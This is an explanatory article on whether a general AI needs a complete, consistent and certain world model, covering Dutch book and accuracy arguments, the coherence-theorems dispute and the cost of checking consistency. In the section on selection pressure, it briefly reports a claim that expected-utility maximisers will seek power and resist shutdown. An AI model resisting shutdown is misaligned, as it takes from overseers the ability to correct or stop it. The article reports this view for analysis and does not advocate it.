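# Consistent or partial and contradictory world models in artificial general intelligence

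## What complete, consistent and certain mean for a world model

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how the world will respond to events and to the agent's own actions. A chess program's model must cover the legal moves and where they lead, while a delivery robot's must cover walls, doors and what happens to a stack of boxes when the robot brakes. One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost every economically useful task about as well as a person. Researchers have long argued over whether such a system needs a world model and, if so, how accurate it must be. They also argue over whether the model has to be complete, free of contradiction and certain, or whether a general AI could work, and work safely, with a model that has gaps, changes from one setting to the next and in places contradicts itself.

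The idea of a world model is older than AI. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, credit the psychologist Kenneth Craik with the suggestion that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Programmers wrote AI's early world models by hand. According to *Business World Model* (2026), Fikes and Nilsson encoded each action in 1971 as an operator with preconditions and effects, so that a program could plan by searching through the states its actions lead to. By 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber was training neural networks to learn a world model instead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the current version as a compact representation of an environment together with a prediction of how it may evolve. Because the representation is compact, it leaves something out. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, takes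 a broader definition from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for whom a world model is a collection of models that an agent can use to judge "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible". This definition allows models in the collection to contradict each other.

### Where a world model sits

Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets from a loading dock to a packing hall, either through corridor B or up a ramp. Its map shows corridor B as open, but its maintenance log, which a different team updates, shows the corridor as closed.

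This robot's world model consists of stored statements that an engineer can print out. An operator for "drive through corridor B", in the style of Fikes and Nilsson, would have the condition that the corridor is open and the effect that the robot is in the packing hall. A contradiction in such a model is easy to point to because it consists of two lines in two files.

The robot could instead hold probabilities for what follows each action in each situation, say 0.95 that it reaches the hall if it enters corridor B and 0.05 that it gets stuck. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "world model" in roughly this way. The environment's transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the paper defines a world model as any approximation of that function whose error on each probability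 stays within a bound ε.

A neural network's weights turn an input into internal activations and those into an output. The network contains no list of statements about the world and usually no table of probabilities. Li and colleagues propose that it contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from the activations. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that receives camera images and internally represents its position on a floor plan. They add conditions so that the definition is not trivial. If an equally simple function could read the same information directly from the camera image, the network has not learned the model, because the data already contained it. The representation should also affect what the network does. In an earlier experiment that they describe, researchers found one neuron that tracked sentiment in a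 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The neuron did not determine the next character by itself, so it modelled only one aspect of the world, and other parts of the network handled the rest.

Li and colleagues deliberately cover only how states are represented and leave the effects of actions to later work. The definition of a world model at the start of this section includes both, but researchers can test for the representation of states more easily.

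The remaining place to look for a world model is an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues recover the transition function from an agent's choices alone, and prove that they can do so for any agent competent enough at a range of multi-step goals. Li and colleagues would not accept behaviour as sufficient evidence. They point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. Richens and colleagues want to know what information an agent's policy must carry, while Li and colleagues want to know how the machine works and whether its success will extend to new inputs. Where a researcher looks for the model also affects what a charge of contradiction means. Two stored statements can contradict each other outright, but a researcher who suspects that a network's activations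 hold contradictory beliefs has to read those beliefs out first, with a probe or a question, and then has to trust the readout.

### Four properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines completeness and consistency for formal systems. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it can prove either the statement or its negation. It is consistent if it cannot prove both for any statement. Similarly, a world model is complete if it has an answer to every question its language can express, and partial if it lacks some of those answers. It is consistent if all the statements it contains can be true together.

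A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three laws for a finite set of possibilities: no credence is negative, the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim is true. An agent is certain that a claim is true when its credence in the claim is 1, and certain that it is false when its credence is 0. A world model is certain in the strong sense if all its credences are 0 or 1.

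A world model can be complete, consistent and certain without being accurate. A map that shows every corridor as open can have all three properties while half the corridors are under repair. A model can also be nearly accurate but inconsistent. The definition that Richens and colleagues use bounds the error on each transition probability separately, so an approximation within 0.02 of the truth could assign 0.96 to reaching the hall and 0.06 to getting stuck, which sum to 1.02 instead of 1.

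A partial model can be consistent. Suppose the robot's language has two questions, whether corridor B is open and whether the ramp is safe, and the robot stores only "corridor B is open". Its model has no answer about the ramp, but it contains no contradiction. Credences can have gaps in the same way, although Bayesians, who study norms for degrees of belief, disagree about this. On the standard formulation, an agent with credences in two claims must also have one in their conjunction. The entry on Bayesian epistemology in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version, defended by the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, under which an agent is coherent if the gaps could be filled without changing its existing credences. A robot with credence 0.7 that corridor B is open, 0.8 that the ramp is safe and none that both are true is coherent on this version, because any number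 from 0.5 to 0.7 would fill the gap.

Doubt does not imply incoherence either. Suppose the robot starts with credence 0.9 that corridor B is open, then finds that the map shows it as open and the log lists it as closed. The map shows an open corridor as open 95 percent of the time and a closed one as open 50 percent of the time, because maps go out of date. The log lists an open corridor as closed 2 percent of the time and a closed one as closed 90 percent of the time. If the two records go wrong independently, the weight for "open" is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0171 and the weight for "closed" is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give coherent credences of about 0.28 and 0.72. The records still conflict, but the robot's evidence is only that the map shows the corridor as open and the log lists it as closed, and both of those are true.

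If the robot had been certain that the log was correct, its credence in "corridor B is open" would have dropped to 0. It could not then have accepted the map's entry as fact, because the standard rule for learning from evidence divides by the prior credence in that evidence, which would have been 0.

Coherent credences can also coexist with an inconsistent set of stored statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes the paradox of the preface, in which a careful author believes each claim in a book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. If the robot has credence 0.99 in each of 500 independent shelf records, its credence that all 500 are right is 0.99 to the power of 500, or under 0.01. If it stores as a plain statement everything it holds above 0.95, it stores all 500 records and also "at least one of these records is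 wrong". Those 501 statements cannot all be true, even though the credences behind them obey the laws of probability.

The properties constrain one another in places. A coherent agent cannot be certain of both halves of a contradiction, because its credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1. It must also be certain of every logical truth, however hard to prove. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem limits how far completeness and consistency can be combined. It shows that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has some statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding axioms never completes such a system, provided that it stays consistent and a mechanical procedure can still recognise the axioms. The theorem has little to do with the gaps in a warehouse map, which an inspector can fill by walking down the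 corridor.

### From one contradiction to every conclusion

Under classical logic the robot's two records are enough to prove anything at all. Reading "closed" as "not open":

1. Corridor B is open, and corridor B is not open. (The map and the log.)
2. Corridor B is open, or the ramp is safe. (From the map's half of line 1, since an "or" statement is true when either part is.)
3. The ramp is safe. (From line 2 and the log's half of line 1, which rules out the other part.)

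Nobody has inspected the ramp, and the same steps would also prove "the ramp is not safe" if line 2 used that statement instead. Logicians use the name "explosion" for the rule that every statement follows from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument for it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Explosion also changes whether the model counts as complete under the definitions above. The two records alone are partial, because neither is about the ramp. If the robot may draw every classical consequence of them, it can derive both yes and no for every question, so the model is complete but worthless.

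How much a contradiction should worry a robot's designer depends on how the robot draws its conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computers commonly hold inconsistent information because of typing errors or because the data come from several sources, and no general algorithm can find every hidden contradiction. Spurious answers are therefore a practical risk for a database that answers queries with a theorem-prover. Paraconsistent logics, which are logics without explosion, are one response to this problem. A robot that checks only its map before choosing a route never writes line 2, but it may drive into a closed corridor.

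Paraconsistent logicians call a theory "coherent" if it does not contain every sentence, so a theory can be inconsistent without being incoherent or absurd, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. But in the dispute over AGI, "coherent" mostly has its probabilistic meaning.

### Three kinds of incoherence, and a fourth thing

Even so, people call at least three separate faults "incoherence", and a repair to one can leave the others where they were.

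Contradictory stored statements are what the robot has in its two files. The fault is logical, and it needs no numbers.

An agent's credences can break the laws of probability without any contradiction among its assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The agent asserts neither outright, but the two credences sum to 1.05 when they should sum to 1. The agent must change at least one of them, but the laws don't determine which. Credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would be coherent, and so would 0.75 and 0.25.

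A system's answers may also change with the wording of a question. Suppose the robot uses a language model as its front end, and a supervisor who asks "Is corridor B open?" gets a yes. An hour later, with nothing changed, "Is corridor B shut?" also gets a yes. Probability theory in its usual form cannot represent this fault. It identifies a claim with the set of possibilities in which the claim is true, so two phrasings of one claim are the same object and can have only one credence. The fault arises in how the system connects words to claims. The network may contain a contradiction, or it may hold a single accurate representation of the corridor that one phrasing fails to activate. Li and colleagues speculate that in general-purpose systems, the most researchers can hope to find is a local world model, one that operates only for some inputs. If they are right, we should expect unstable answers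 of this kind.

The last two faults are hard to tell apart in a network because a tester can usually measure its credences only by asking questions, and the wording can affect the answers. If the front end gives 0.8 for "open" and 0.6 for "shut", the network's credences may actually sum to 1.4, or the system may just tend to answer yes.

All three are faults in how an agent represents the world, unlike incoherent preferences. A robot that prefers the ramp to corridor B, corridor B to the goods lift and the goods lift to the ramp has circular preferences, and it could have them even if all its credences were correct. The statistician Leonard Savage connected preferences to credences by proving that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of coherent credences. But such a description may fit an agent that has learned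 nothing about its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random. Their definition of a competent agent does not require it to satisfy axioms of this kind, and they report that current systems do not satisfy them.

These distinctions help separate the main positions on what a general AI needs. Some theorists hold that coherence is required, because an incoherent agent will act against its own goals in ways that a sufficiently capable agent would not. Others treat coherence as an ideal that no real agent reaches, though agents do better the closer they get. A third group holds that beliefs summarise the evidence so far, which may well conflict, rather than describe the world. Many paraconsistent logicians expect contradictions to be unavoidable, and look for ways to reason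 that stop them from affecting unrelated conclusions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can leave much of the world out of its internal model and look again when it needs to know.

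## The case that a capable agent must be coherent

People who think that a capable agent must be coherent claim that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability does worse than it could have done with the information it already has. A coherent agent can still be unsure of almost every fact about its surroundings. Philosophers have defended the claim with arguments about money and about accuracy. Some writers on AI safety go further and predict that whatever process produces a highly capable agent will also remove its incoherence, because incoherence wastes resources.

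### Two tickets for $1.20

Suppose the warehouse robot has credence 0.6 that corridor B is open and credence 0.6 that it is closed. It will then pay up to $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the corridor is open, and the same for one that returns $1 if it is closed. If a bookie sells it both tickets at that price, the robot loses $0.20, because it has paid $1.20 and exactly one of the tickets will return $1. If both credences were 0.4, the robot would instead sell the bookie both tickets for $0.80 and owe $1.

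Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Bruno de Finetti later called credences "coherent" if they allow no Dutch book. The general theorem is that if the prices an agent regards as fair violate any law of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Each bet is fair by the agent's own figures, so the loss appears only when the bets are added up. For the robot, the first ticket has a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing $0.60, which averages to zero.

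Coherence protects an agent from this kind of loss, at least for finite sets of bets, as Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955. A robot with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 pays $1 for the pair of tickets and gets $1 back. A bookie can also guarantee himself a profit if an agent revises its credences by any rule other than the standard one, which the robot used to weigh its map against its log. He does this by placing some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards.

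Money is only one way to show the fault. The pair of tickets is equivalent to a dollar, but the robot values it at $1.20. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* opens with a comparison that supports them. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, and someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" falls short in much the same way.

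### Less error whichever is true

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) looked for a reason to be coherent based on truth instead of profit. He proposed that a rational agent should try to hold credences as close as possible to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. Squared error is one common measure of closeness.

The robot has a credence of 0.6 that corridor B is open and 0.6 that it is closed. If the corridor is open, these credences miss the truth by 0.4 and 0.6, and the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it is closed, the two errors swap places and the total is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so the robot can reduce its error without learning anything about the corridor. No pair of credences gets below 0.50 in both cases, because the two totals always add up to at least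 1.

The general pattern can be seen in a diagram with the credence in "open" on one axis and the credence in "closed" on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and all the coherent credences lie on the straight line between those points. From any point off the line, the nearest point on it is closer to both ends. Joyce's example starts with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, which sum to less than 1, and moves them to 0.7 and 0.3. He measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared errors. The score falls from 0.10 to 0.09 if the claim is true and from 0.50 to 0.49 if it is false.

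Joyce argues that every incoherent set of credences has some coherent rival that is more accurate in every case. Moving to the nearest coherent point reduces total squared error by the squared distance to the line, which is only 0.02 for the robot, so mild incoherence adds little error on this measure. A coherent agent can also be much less accurate than an incoherent one. If the corridor is open, credences of 0.9 that it is open and 0.2 that it is not have a squared error of 0.05, while the coherent pair 0.3 and 0.7 has 0.98.

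Squared error is not the only possible measure, so Joyce set conditions that any reasonable measure should meet and argued that the result holds for all measures that meet them. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, rejects two of these conditions as implausible and argues that the proof fails without them. The argument also depends on the corridor being either open or closed, but not both. A logician who thinks that some contradictions are true could add a case in which it is both. In that case the robot's 0.6 and 0.6 have an error of 0.32, while 0.5 and 0.5, which have less error in the other two cases, have an error of 0.50. Few people would want the extra case for an ordinary corridor. Joyce calls it a "useful fiction" that an agent has an exact credence in every claim, so he is not arguing that an agent needs an opinion on everything.

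### From waste to selection

To predict anything about AI from either argument, someone also has to explain why a capable system would end up without the fault. Steve Omohundro did so in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) quotes his version of the argument among many others. Omohundro wrote that a system can represent its preferences by an expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a value, weights the value by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total.

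Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, points to many theorems that have different starting points but all lead to probabilities and utilities, and says that no rival theory has comparable support. In a dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo, he describes the structures behind expected utility as the parts of an agent that "are good at stuff and do the work". On this view, an agent gets things done to the extent that its thinking approximates those structures, so it does not have to be perfectly coherent.

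The argument needs four premises:

1. For every agent whose choices do not fit expected utility, there is some situation in which it gives up something it wants and gets nothing in return.
2. Such situations come up often enough, and cost enough, to matter.
3. Training, competition or the agent's changes to itself respond to those losses.
4. The response removes the incoherence, instead of avoiding the losses in some cheaper way.

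Thornley summarises the argument by replacing the last three with the single claim that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The conclusion matters because people who accept it usually add that expected-utility maximisers will seek power and resist being shut down.

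### Whether anyone collects

An incoherent robot loses nothing if no bookie turns up, and it can refuse to bet if one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the trouble with incoherence can only be that it makes losses possible, not that it leads to actual ones. Incoherence also makes gains possible. If a careless buyer pays the robot $0.60 for each of the two tickets, the robot collects $1.20 and owes only $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". He also shows how to repair the original argument by assuming that agents accept any bet that is fair or better. A coherent robot values the pair of tickets at $1, so it would also sell the pair for $1.20, but only the incoherent robot would buy it at that price.

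A working robot cannot refuse every bet, because acting under uncertainty is a kind of betting. Suppose that booking a forklift at the far end of corridor B will save ten minutes if the corridor is open, and clearing the ramp will save ten minutes if it is closed. If the robot has credence 0.6 in each possibility, it will spend up to six minutes on each preparation, and so up to twelve minutes to save exactly ten. It can lose time this way without an opponent, but only if the two preparations together take between ten and twelve minutes. If each takes four minutes, the robot spends eight minutes to save ten, and its incoherence does no harm.

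The robot could also keep its credences and change how it acts on them. The philosopher Pruss describes a way to set prices from inconsistent credences that avoids every Dutch book, provided the credences satisfy certain axioms. The simplest precaution would be to value the robot's bets together, which takes some memory and arithmetic. Once it holds the first ticket, it can work out that buying the second for $0.60 would guarantee a loss of $0.20, and decline.

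Fixing the credences after a loss may also be cheaper than preventing the loss. If an audit of the two credences costs one cent of computing time and the robot meets a bookie once in every thousand opportunities, each audit saves an average of 0.02 cents. The robot should skip the audit and fix the credences when it loses money. If the stakes are large or the first loss is irreversible, the audit is worth doing.

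Some incoherence is also hard for an opponent to find. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dutch books and decision theory* gives the example of a seller who offers tickets on n complicated statements. Each ticket costs $1 and pays n + 1 dollars if its statement is true. Buying every ticket costs n dollars and guarantees a profit only if at least one statement has to be true, and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding that. A seller with incoherent prices may therefore be safe from exploitation because no buyer can tell that the prices are incoherent.

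The opposite problem arises when the agent bets against someone who knows the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that must set odds on a claim it knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. An opponent who knows can win for certain against any odds except 0 and 1, so the agent may do best to pick one of these and hope it is right. Yet its evidence may support a credence near 0.5. That credence is incoherent, because the laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, but it seems more reasonable than certainty either way. Logical induction, a more recent theory of credences in unproved claims, starts from this difficulty.

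Training can reduce incoherence without any betting, because many training methods penalise inaccurate predictions directly. Suppose that corridor B is open on 90 percent of days, and that training adjusts the robot's credences that it is open and that it is closed to reduce their total squared error, averaged over days. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an average error of 0.52. Credences of 0.9 and 0.2 are still incoherent, but their average error is 0.19, close to the minimum of 0.18 for credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Nearly all the improvement comes from learning how often the corridor is open. Training that continues for long enough on both questions would also remove the last 0.01, but it would have little effect on pairs of claims that the training data rarely test. Finding out how coherent trained language models are requires measurement.

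Competition between agents also selects for total performance. A rival that avoids bad bets but plans its routes badly may still lose to the incoherent robot. An agent that can modify itself could correct its own faults directly, but it would first have to find them, and it might reasonably spend the time on something else. One participant in the debate over Thornley's essay recalls that Yudkowsky considers it possible, though very difficult, to build a superintelligence that stably believes a logical falsehood. If that is right, selection makes coherence likely but not inevitable.

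### The dispute over the theorems

Thornley objects to the first premise. He argues that writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years without checking what those theorems prove. He says none of the theorems shows that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility.

| Result | What it establishes | Connection to losses |
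|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | None |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | None |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities | None |
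| Dutch book theorem | Incoherent credences allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss | Direct, but only for credences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that rules nothing out | Direct, but only for complete and transitive preferences |

Completeness in this table is a property of preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent could have a world model that contains an answer to every question in the model's language and still have incomplete preferences.

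Thornley distinguishes indifference from having no preference at all by whether a small bonus creates a preference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot receives an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap does not fit expected utility theory, which assigns each option a number, so that an extra dollar would break any tie.

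The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested how someone might exploit gaps in an agent's preferences, and Johan Gustafsson later developed the idea in a book on money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may trade them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg. It now has the egg without the dollar, which it likes less than what it had at the start.

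The agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it therefore keeps the album. He proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson has a stronger version of the pump, in which an agent that follows its preferences must lose. That version relies on the principle that only the options still ahead should affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley replies that an advanced agent may take its past choices into account.

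The agent does need a memory, or some other way to take account of past offers. John Wentworth had earlier proposed a simpler policy, in which the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This protects the dollar in the example above. But if the agent starts with only the egg, and could trade it for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar, it refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

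In a February 2023 discussion of Thornley's essay, the researcher Rohin Shah replied that theorems about losses do exist, and he proved a simple one. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no round trip through several worlds costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it would demand money to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he thought the definition strange and the weakness already familiar. They also agreed that coherence alone does not establish that AI is dangerous. That conclusion needs a separate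 argument that the AI will have goals.

Other critics tried to defend completeness. One suggested that a trader running a money pump could swap any two options between which the agent has no preference, in either direction, since the agent would have no reason to object. But an agent that foresees the whole series of trades does have a reason, because it prefers the option it starts with to the one it would end up with. A better reply is that an agent that sticks to its past choices will increasingly behave as if its preferences were complete, so an observer who saw only its later trades might find a utility function that fits them. This is plausible for options that recur, though the function could depend on the order in which the agent first met them. Another critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences, and Thornley answered that he was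 working on one.

The objection succeeds against the first premise as Omohundro stated it. An agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid every loss of the kind in the egg example, so a designer cannot infer from a system's capability alone that it will maximise expected utility. Circular preferences are harder to defend, since Shah's theorem shows how an agent willing to pay for every switch can lose money through them.

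### What this requires of a world model

Thornley's objection does not affect the Dutch book theorem, because that theorem constrains credences, not preferences. The theorem is also the part of the case that bears most directly on world models. If an agent has credences in both "open" and "closed" and acts on each separately, it can face a certain loss when they do not sum to 1.

If the robot has no credence about the ramp, it has no price at which it regards a bet on the ramp as fair, so a bookie has no price to exploit. The robot may still pass up good opportunities because it knows too little. The Dutch book argument therefore does not support the need for a complete world model. It also does not directly count against contradictory stored statements, because a robot whose plain records contradict each other can still bet coherently if it sets its prices by the credences behind the records.

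The argument does apply to answers that change with the wording of a question. Suppose the robot's front end gives a probability of 0.4 for "corridor B is closed" and 0.6 for "corridor B is shut". A bookie buys a $1 ticket on the first statement from the robot for $0.40 and sells the robot a $1 ticket on the second for $0.60. Because the two statements mean the same thing, the payouts cancel and the robot loses $0.20.

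None of these results requires the world model to be accurate. Under the complete class theorem, a robot that starts with credence 0.99 that every corridor is closed can follow an undominated policy if it gives every possibility some chance and maximises expected utility from there, though it would be slow. The selection argument's pressure towards coherence is strongest where an agent often faces the same uncertainty, acts on several related credences at once and suffers losses from its mistakes. A warehouse robot that plans a thousand routes a day has good reason to make its credences about corridors nearly coherent, but much less reason to check them against its credences about the weather in another city.

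## Why an agent with limited resources cannot check all its beliefs

Even when incoherence is harmful, an agent has to find it before it can remove it. The warehouse robot can compare two entries about corridor B in an instant. Comparing all its beliefs with one another is a much larger task, and some obstacles would remain however fast its processor was.

### The cost of checking

A truth table can test whether a set of statements is consistent. Each row makes every basic proposition either true or false, and the set is consistent if all its statements come out true in at least one row. Two propositions need 4 rows, ten need 1,024, and each further proposition doubles the number. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the example of a truth table for 138 independent propositions, far fewer than any person believes. The table has 2^138 rows, or about 3.5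 × 10^41. A machine that checked 10^18 rows a second, roughly the number of arithmetic operations the largest supercomputers perform each second, would need about 11 million billion years, some 800,000 times the age of the universe.

A truth table is a crude method, and nobody would use one on the robot's 500 shelf records. If each record is about a different shelf, no two of them can conflict. The difficulty comes from statements that connect propositions, such as "if shelf 12 is full, then shelf 40 or shelf 41 is empty". Satisfiability is the question of whether any row of the truth table makes a whole set of such statements true. It belongs to NP, the class of problems where a machine can quickly verify a proposed solution, but finding a row that works may take far longer. Cook's theorem shows that satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would provide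 a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this as an unproved conjecture. Carapezza and D'Agostino (2010) use Cook's theorem against what they call the "myth of instant rationality", the idea that in a perfect language all logical relations would be immediately visible.

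Replacing plain statements with probabilities does not avoid heavy computation. To store a separate probability for every combination of answers to 138 yes-or-no questions, the robot would need almost as many numbers as the truth table has rows. A Bayesian network needs far fewer because, for each question, it stores only the probability of a yes for each combination of answers to the few other questions on which it directly depends. If no question depends directly on more than three others, 138 questions need at most 1,104 numbers. The credences the network defines are automatically coherent, but the robot still has to calculate them.

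Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. To see why, suppose that coin tosses settle the basic propositions in a network and a final variable records whether all the robot's statements are true. The probability that they are all true is above zero exactly when the statements are consistent, so a method that calculated it quickly in every case would also solve satisfiability quickly. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximating the answer is NP-hard in general. A robot can therefore store coherent credences without being able to work out what they are, and if it uses quick estimates instead, those may not be coherent.

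These results are about the hardest cases, so a method could still be fast on nearly every problem an agent meets. Programs for satisfiability often solve industrial problems with far more than 138 variables, and Bayesian networks whose connections form a tree are easy to query. *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management* presents a method for rule bases that contain only simple implications, such as "if the ramp is wet, the ramp is closed". Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule base. If there is an inconsistency, the method also finds a minimal cycle of rules, which shows an expert what to correct.

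A designer could try to keep an agent's beliefs within such easy classes, but the computer scientist Donald Perlis doubts that this would suit a general agent. In *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, he points out that consistency can be established only under severe restrictions on the language and the rules of inference, while an agent with common sense cannot control what people tell it or what ideas it comes across. He expects household robots to leave the factory with contradictions hidden too deeply for their designers to notice. Whether a general AI's beliefs would mostly be easy to check is still an open question, which the worst-case theorems do not answer.

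### Limits on self-knowledge

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms. More computing time would not remove this limit. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because by the principle of explosion an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

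The same difficulty affects arguments about human minds. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind is not algorithmic or there is some truth of arithmetic that it cannot master, or both. Charlesworth (2016) points out that Gödel's argument assumes that any formal system able to match our powers of deduction would be consistent. He calls this "a strong infallibility assumption", because even the slightest inconsistency would make every statement provable in the system.

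Gödel's theorem is a practical problem for an agent that acts only on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on an agent that builds a successor only if it can prove that doing so will achieve its goal. To do this, the agent must prove that the successor's logic is consistent, which it can do only if that logic is weaker than its own. If each successor builds another, each has a weaker logic than the one before.

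Hibbard replies that agents don't need a logic to which Gödel's theorem applies. Gödel's proof depends on the infinite set of natural numbers, but the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. He uses an estimate of at most 2^(10^124) possible states over the next trillion years. In a theory about a finite set of things, every general statement can be rewritten as statements about the individual things, joined by "and" or "or". If a warehouse has three corridors, "every corridor is open" means "corridor A is open and corridor B is open and corridor C is open", while "some corridor is open" uses "or" in place of "and". Every statement can then be evaluated as true or false, so the theory is complete and consistent, and people can know this without a proof from inside the theory. The theory cannot express its own consistency in the way Gödel's theorem requires, because that would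 be a claim about infinitely many proofs.

Hibbard concedes that the rewritten statements may be too long for a real agent to evaluate. The agent would then have to search for proofs and would fail to answer some questions, but it would never prove a contradiction. This is a good answer to Gödel, but it does not help with the robot's map and log, because the guarantee covers a theory whose axioms describe a definite finite world, and no possible world fits both records. To find out whether its stored statements fit any world, the robot still has to solve the satisfiability problem. He also warns that proofs about an agent's surroundings are no more reliable than its assumptions about its observations and memory.

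A finite memory causes a further problem when it is part of the world that the agent has to model. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, discusses this problem. Suppose the robot's memory has n bits, and so 2^n possible states. The warehouse contains this memory and a door that can be open or shut. If the two can vary independently, the warehouse has at least 2^(n+1) states, so at least two of them must correspond to the same state of the memory. The robot therefore cannot represent every difference in a world that includes itself. It can compress regular parts of the world, such as a hundred identical shelves, but it has no guarantee that the rest is regular. Standard Bayesian learning usually assumes that the agent's starting hypotheses include the true description of the world, and an agent smaller than its world may not be able to hold that description. This limits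 how complete the agent's model can be, but a model that leaves out the door can still be consistent.

### Knowing that some of one's conclusions are wrong

A much smaller set of beliefs can also lead to contradiction if the agent understands how it reached them. People draw many everyday conclusions by default. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, because they know of no reason to think otherwise, and withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is an ostrich. *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (Perlis, 1986) calls the move from a tentative conclusion to a plain belief a "jump" and the repair after a conflict a "fix".

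He then considers a reasoner with two further abilities that seem sensible. It can list the conclusions it has reached by default, and it knows that defaults sometimes fail, so it believes that at least one of the conclusions it still holds is false. He calls the first ability "recollective" and the second "Socratic". He proves that no reasoner with both can be consistent, because it would believe each of the conclusions it still holds, B1 to Bn, and also believe that they are not all true.

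In his example, a zookeeper's records list 1,000 birds as healthy and able to fly. The zookeeper believes this of each bird, so he will not leave any cage open or send any particular bird to the vet. But he also believes that some of the birds are ill and cannot fly, so he worries when the vet is late.

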